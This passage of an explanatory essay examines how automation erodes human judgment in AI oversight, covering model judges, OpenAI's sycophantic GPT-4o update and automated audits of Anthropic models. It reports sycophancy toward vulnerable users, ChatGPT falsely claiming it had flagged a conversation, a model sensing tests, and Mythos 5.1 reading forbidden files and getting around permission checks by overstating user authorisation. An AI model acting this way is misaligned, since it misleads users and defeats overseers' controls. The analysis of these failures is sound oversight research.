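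### Regular work without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was unrealistic. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled periods when doctors work with the AI off.

The Polish centres were in effect already doing this, because the AI was off on some days. After the AI was introduced, the doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47 percent) without it, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause or doing nearly half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. The doctors in Okumura's study also worked both with and without AI, and their detection did not decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so neither shows how much unaided work a person needs.

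Switching off useful software can harm the people it helps. In one randomised trial described by Sánchez, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If that gain is real, patients are less likely to have an adenoma found on days when their doctors practise their skills without AI.

Moderators could practise with less harm to users by spending an hour each day judging posts that the software has already handled, without seeing its decisions. The software's decision would stand unless the moderator disagreed and another person confirmed the error. The randomly selected posts would also give the company an audit of the software. Specialists should add some difficult posts, since a random sample will mostly consist of easy cases. Moderators also need to learn how their decisions turned out, because practice without feedback may make them more confident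 but no more accurate.

Rotation would still fail if the company treated the unaided hour as lost output and cut it whenever the queue grew. Rotation would also expose moderators to more disturbing posts, so the company should exclude some kinds of material from it.

### What European law requires

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to complain about moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. They can complain when a platform removes their post or suspends their account, and also when it refuses to remove something they reported. The platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small companies are mostly exempt.

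The article does not require a person to take part in the original decision, so someone who never complains may never get human review. Meta's plans of March 2026 promised a human decision only on appeals against disabled accounts, but in the EU the article also requires staff to be involved when a user complains about the removal of a single post.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, but it covers a different group of systems. Developers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since all the physicians in it had learned to evaluate AI critically.

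These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not ordinary content moderation or news ranking, so Article 14 will not require MSN or Facebook to put an editor back in charge.

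Article 20 therefore matters more for the platforms, and it leaves open how closely staff must look at each complaint. A platform might claim to comply by having qualified employees confirm hundreds of proposed answers an hour. Green's approach would require it to show that those employees catch mistakes. The platform could test this by adding complaints with known answers to the queue, some with wrong proposed answers, and then publish how many of the wrong ones staff reversed.

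## Is the same judgment being lost in the oversight of AI systems?

Some of the same judgment is being lost in the oversight of AI systems, though less simply than at Facebook or MSN. AI companies have relied on people to rate a model's answers, test the model before release and read records of what it did. Other models now do much of this work, but people still write many of the principles, scoring guides and test scenarios, so some of their judgment enters earlier in the process. In the best-documented failure, OpenAI's release in April 2025 of a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, human testers had noticed that something was wrong, but the company trusted its measurements more.

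### From raters to model judges

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, then is trained further to make its answers more useful. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score millions of answers, so even with this method people judge only a small sample.

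In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published constitutional AI, a method that used a model to make some of the judgments that people had made before. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and those choices helped to train the reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

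Anthropic still uses both approaches. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company trains the model to match a written constitution. It also pays workers on outside platforms to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones. The *System Card* does not give these workers' share of the rating.

A scoring guide, or rubric, breaks a judgment into separate points. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote down what a good answer in each conversation should include or avoid, and a model checks answers against their list. The physicians don't have to read every answer, because the guide contains their judgment. But a new model may give a kind of dangerous answer that the physicians didn't anticipate, and lose no points for it.

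### Google's raters

In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers from Google's AI products were laid off without warning, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarises WIRED's investigation. Most worked for GlobalLogic, which had hired as many as 2,000 "super raters", including writers and teachers. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was training a system that could rate answers automatically, but it is not clear that AI was the reason for the layoffs.

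Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside knew whether that system was ready to replace people. Many of the workers blamed their complaints about pay instead. They had tried to form a union, and two complained to the National Labor Relations Board of retaliation. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the raters' employment.

The raters' working conditions also limited the value of their judgment. According to Android Authority, they were once told to skip any prompt that needed expertise they lacked, but that rule later changed. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes a rater under pressure to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. A good model might well judge such answers better than a hurried person with no medical training.

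Google told the Guardian that raters' scores help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, dismissing raters would mainly make it harder for Google to notice problems, much as Facebook lost its estimate of violent content when its reviewers went home in 2020.

### How far do model judges agree with people?

Model judges agree with people fairly well on everyday questions. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 preferred the same answer as people in more than 80 percent of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. OpenAI reported that its HealthBench grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Agreement is lower where the criteria are vaguer, as with the newsworthiness scores in Hagar and colleagues' test, but the people in that test barely agreed with each other either.

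A judge that agrees with people can still be wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research by Anthropic in which models of human preferences often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed a user's misconception over an accurate one. A judge that copied those preferences perfectly would also reward flattery, and a reference standard built from ordinary users' choices has the same defect.

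Model judges may also favour output from their own model family. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models gave records higher scores when told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did so measurably, but for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the difference was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The small difference is reassuring about favouritism, but the test can't detect a misconception that the judge shares with the model it is judging, since the judge would approve the mistake whatever the label.

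### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to the model's personality and abilities. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

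During training, several reward signals determine which answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how this can happen, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the users' signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid answer. If the users' signal makes up 40 percent of the total, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours the flattering answer. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

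*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose which version to release. Engineers made many candidates and tested the best few on some users. The one that staff called HH did best, but it then went through a "vibe check", OpenAI's informal name for having experienced staff talk to a model and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and true to the company's guidelines.

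| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test on a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and came back more often |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

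OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released HH, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Another said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

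By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving acceptably. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April, three days after completing the release, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word in its own discussions but described the problem more vaguely to the people who made the decision. The warning would have been harder to dismiss if the team had called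 the problem sycophancy, because OpenAI's published guidelines already prohibited it.

The testers were in the loop in that they checked the model before its release, but they had no veto. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' judgment. But the A/B test recorded the preferences of real users, so OpenAI favored other people's opinions, as well as automated results, over the testers' judgment. A homepage editor is in much the same position when readers click on a story the editor thinks is unimportant, though editors at the publisher Simon studied could still say that the clicks didn't matter.

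### Should OpenAI have trusted its testers?

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) is sympathetic to the people who had to decide without knowing, as we do now, that the testers were right. Lambert writes that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them. OpenAI also had perhaps hundreds of measurements, nearly all favourable, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

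The warning deserved more weight if testers rarely give one. OpenAI would learn little if they said that every second model feels off, but if they said it about only one in 20, the company should probably delay the release. OpenAI did not report how often its testers raise such concerns, and GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year, too few to show how reliable the warnings are.

Human testing did not reliably prevent the problem either. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no objection to GG from the testers before its release in March. If there was none, the testers missed a milder case of the same fault.

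What the testers noticed was not hard to put into words, even if their first reaction may have been tacit in Polanyi's sense. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had people researching related problems, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, turned those into a test and compared HH with older versions. Facebook's curators could similarly set a timer on a doubtful topic and look again. A delay of a few days would have been a much smaller setback for OpenAI than abandoning the update.

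### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not published any technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them. It was also still unclear who had approved the April release.

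There is better evidence that the models improved. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged their delusions more. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns across a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved its safeguards for long conversations.

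The pressure that favoured HH continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" because of competition. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company with a growth target can still hold back a bad model, but the target makes it more obvious what the company loses by waiting.

Later documents also show how much still depends on the people who read the test results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Anthropic reported a decline in the handling of self-harm risks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. The tests had detected these declines, and people then decided that they should not prevent a release. That might be reasonable if the declines were small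 or other safeguards covered them. None of this evidence shows whether an expert's bad feeling, without a poor score to support it, would now stop a launch at OpenAI.

### Automated audits

Anthropic has automated something close to a vibe check. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. An investigator model simulated about 1,150 handwritten scenarios with the model under test, writing the user's messages and any tool results. It could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A separate judge model then scored each transcript on about 30 qualities, including honesty and safety. Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions, about two per scenario.

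A person spending 15 minutes on each record would need 575 hours to read them all, and would have to start again for the next version. The investigator can also follow up an odd reply, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. People supply much of the judgment in advance, as they do at Swedish Radio, where editors rate stories and software arranges them, but they may still fail to imagine an important scenario.

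Anthropic now features the audit's results prominently in its announcements. In July 2026 it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on the audit, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic is at least not publishing only flattering results, since it reported this small decline, and it also discusses the audit's possible blind spots.

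A model may detect signs that it is being tested, whereas a news story is the same whether or not an editor is reading it. According to *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, the model internally represented the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of the audit's records. This makes the audit a less certain guide to ordinary use, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result.

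Anthropic has kept other sources of evidence. Its system cards for Mythos Preview in April and Claude Sonnet 5 in June each have a section on informal reports from staff who had tried the model. The September card has no separate section for such reports, though staff may still make them. Outside evaluators also test the models, but Anthropic runs most of the evaluations itself. The June and September cards include Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, which may catch omissions but is not an independent check.

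Automation has not always meant fewer checks. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review before allowing internal use, according to *Section 1*.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta has automated an earlier stage of oversight, in which staff consider what could go wrong with a new feature or AI product before its release. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

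Previously, a change could not go out to billions of users until reviewers approved it. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for their help.

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

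Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called the report a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said Meta was automating the parts of its decisions that people could write down ahead of time. For example, a new product could be checked against human-written rules on deleting data before a final human review. Anything the rules didn't cover would go to a person.

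The disagreement is partly about words. If people write a rule and software applies it, Sherman can truthfully say that people made the decision, even though critics are right that nobody looked at the product. Having software apply written rules works well for tasks such as deleting data after 90 days, but is less suited to noticing a danger that the questionnaire doesn't ask about. The system can send a new kind of risk to a person only if the product team or the software recognises it as new.

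Product teams also have a reason to overlook problems, because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more positive about automation. She thought it could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, as long as people kept checking the systems.

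In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 employees from its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said technology could now handle routine processes. If the dismissed employees mainly did routine work, Meta may have kept the expertise it promised to use on hard cases, but it has not said how many specialists remain.

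By March 2026, AI had a larger role than Sherman's account suggested. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and important problems. He wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti does not say whether the experts check every result or only a sample. If they see the AI's answer first, automation bias could weaken their check.

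The new system has advantages. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year under hundreds of data protection laws, more than any reviewer could remember. Software can also find a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is cheaper to fix. But Meta has not said how many risks the old or the new process missed.

EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product. It also notes that Meta changed its limits on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors only after several news outlets reported on them. That example counts against Meta's policies at least as much as against its software, because an automated reviewer that applied a bad policy perfectly would approve the harm the policy allowed.

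### Who finds what in the records?

Careful reading can still turn up things nobody had thought to search for. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read all the conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged. Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), which would lead a person who relied on it to think help was coming.

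OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search for psychological distress. Its systems had therefore missed such conversations, rather than examined them and wrongly cleared them. Software can look for a false promise of this kind once someone has described it.

An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 also saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The incident doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring failed, since that monitoring covers use inside the company.

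Software does better when the problem is rare and someone has already defined it. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, so a person reading outputs at random would hardly ever find one.

OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people. A reader like Adler could have recognized the danger from a single conversation, but not how many people it affected.

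### How far does the comparison with editing hold?

Part of the comparison holds well. Clicks on a homepage and return visits to ChatGPT both measure what people like, and someone has to decide when that is a poor guide to what is good for them. Meta's questionnaire has the same limits as Facebook's written rules for Trending. But AI developers have the advantage of being able to repeat a test. An editor can't rerun yesterday's front page with a different headline to see whether it would have misled fewer people. OpenAI could give HH and an older model the same thousand questions and count the flattering answers.

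The risk of shared errors is greater when one AI model checks another. Reporters and editors often share assumptions too, but a person checking a machine-written headline has learned about the world very differently from the machine. If a model gives 2,000 bad answers out of 100,000 and an independent judge catches 80 percent of them, 400 get through. If the judge shares the misconception behind half of the bad answers, it will miss those 1,000 and another 200 of the rest, so 1,200 get through, three times as many.

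Some of the work is also too difficult for people to judge, so automation isn't removing a judgment they were able to make. Anyone who read MSN's entry for the Ottawa food bank could see what was wrong with it, but few people can tell whether a new piece of mathematics is correct. Georgetown Law quotes researchers who warn that models may learn to give answers that only "appear correct to us" on tasks where people can't supervise them accurately. Having a person review such work adds little unless that person has other help, such as a program that checks each step of a proof.

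The most worrying difference is that many AI failures are seen only by people who wouldn't object. A columnist noticed the food bank entry, and the BBC complained about Apple's false summary, but flattery tends to please the person it harms. One of the first signs of trouble with ChatGPT, in March 2025, was a series of emails to Altman and other executives from people delighted by their conversations with it. HH drew complaints within days because its flattery was so crude, and a subtler version might have drawn very few. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 worked around a permission check to complete a user's task, and the user would probably have seen only that the work was done.
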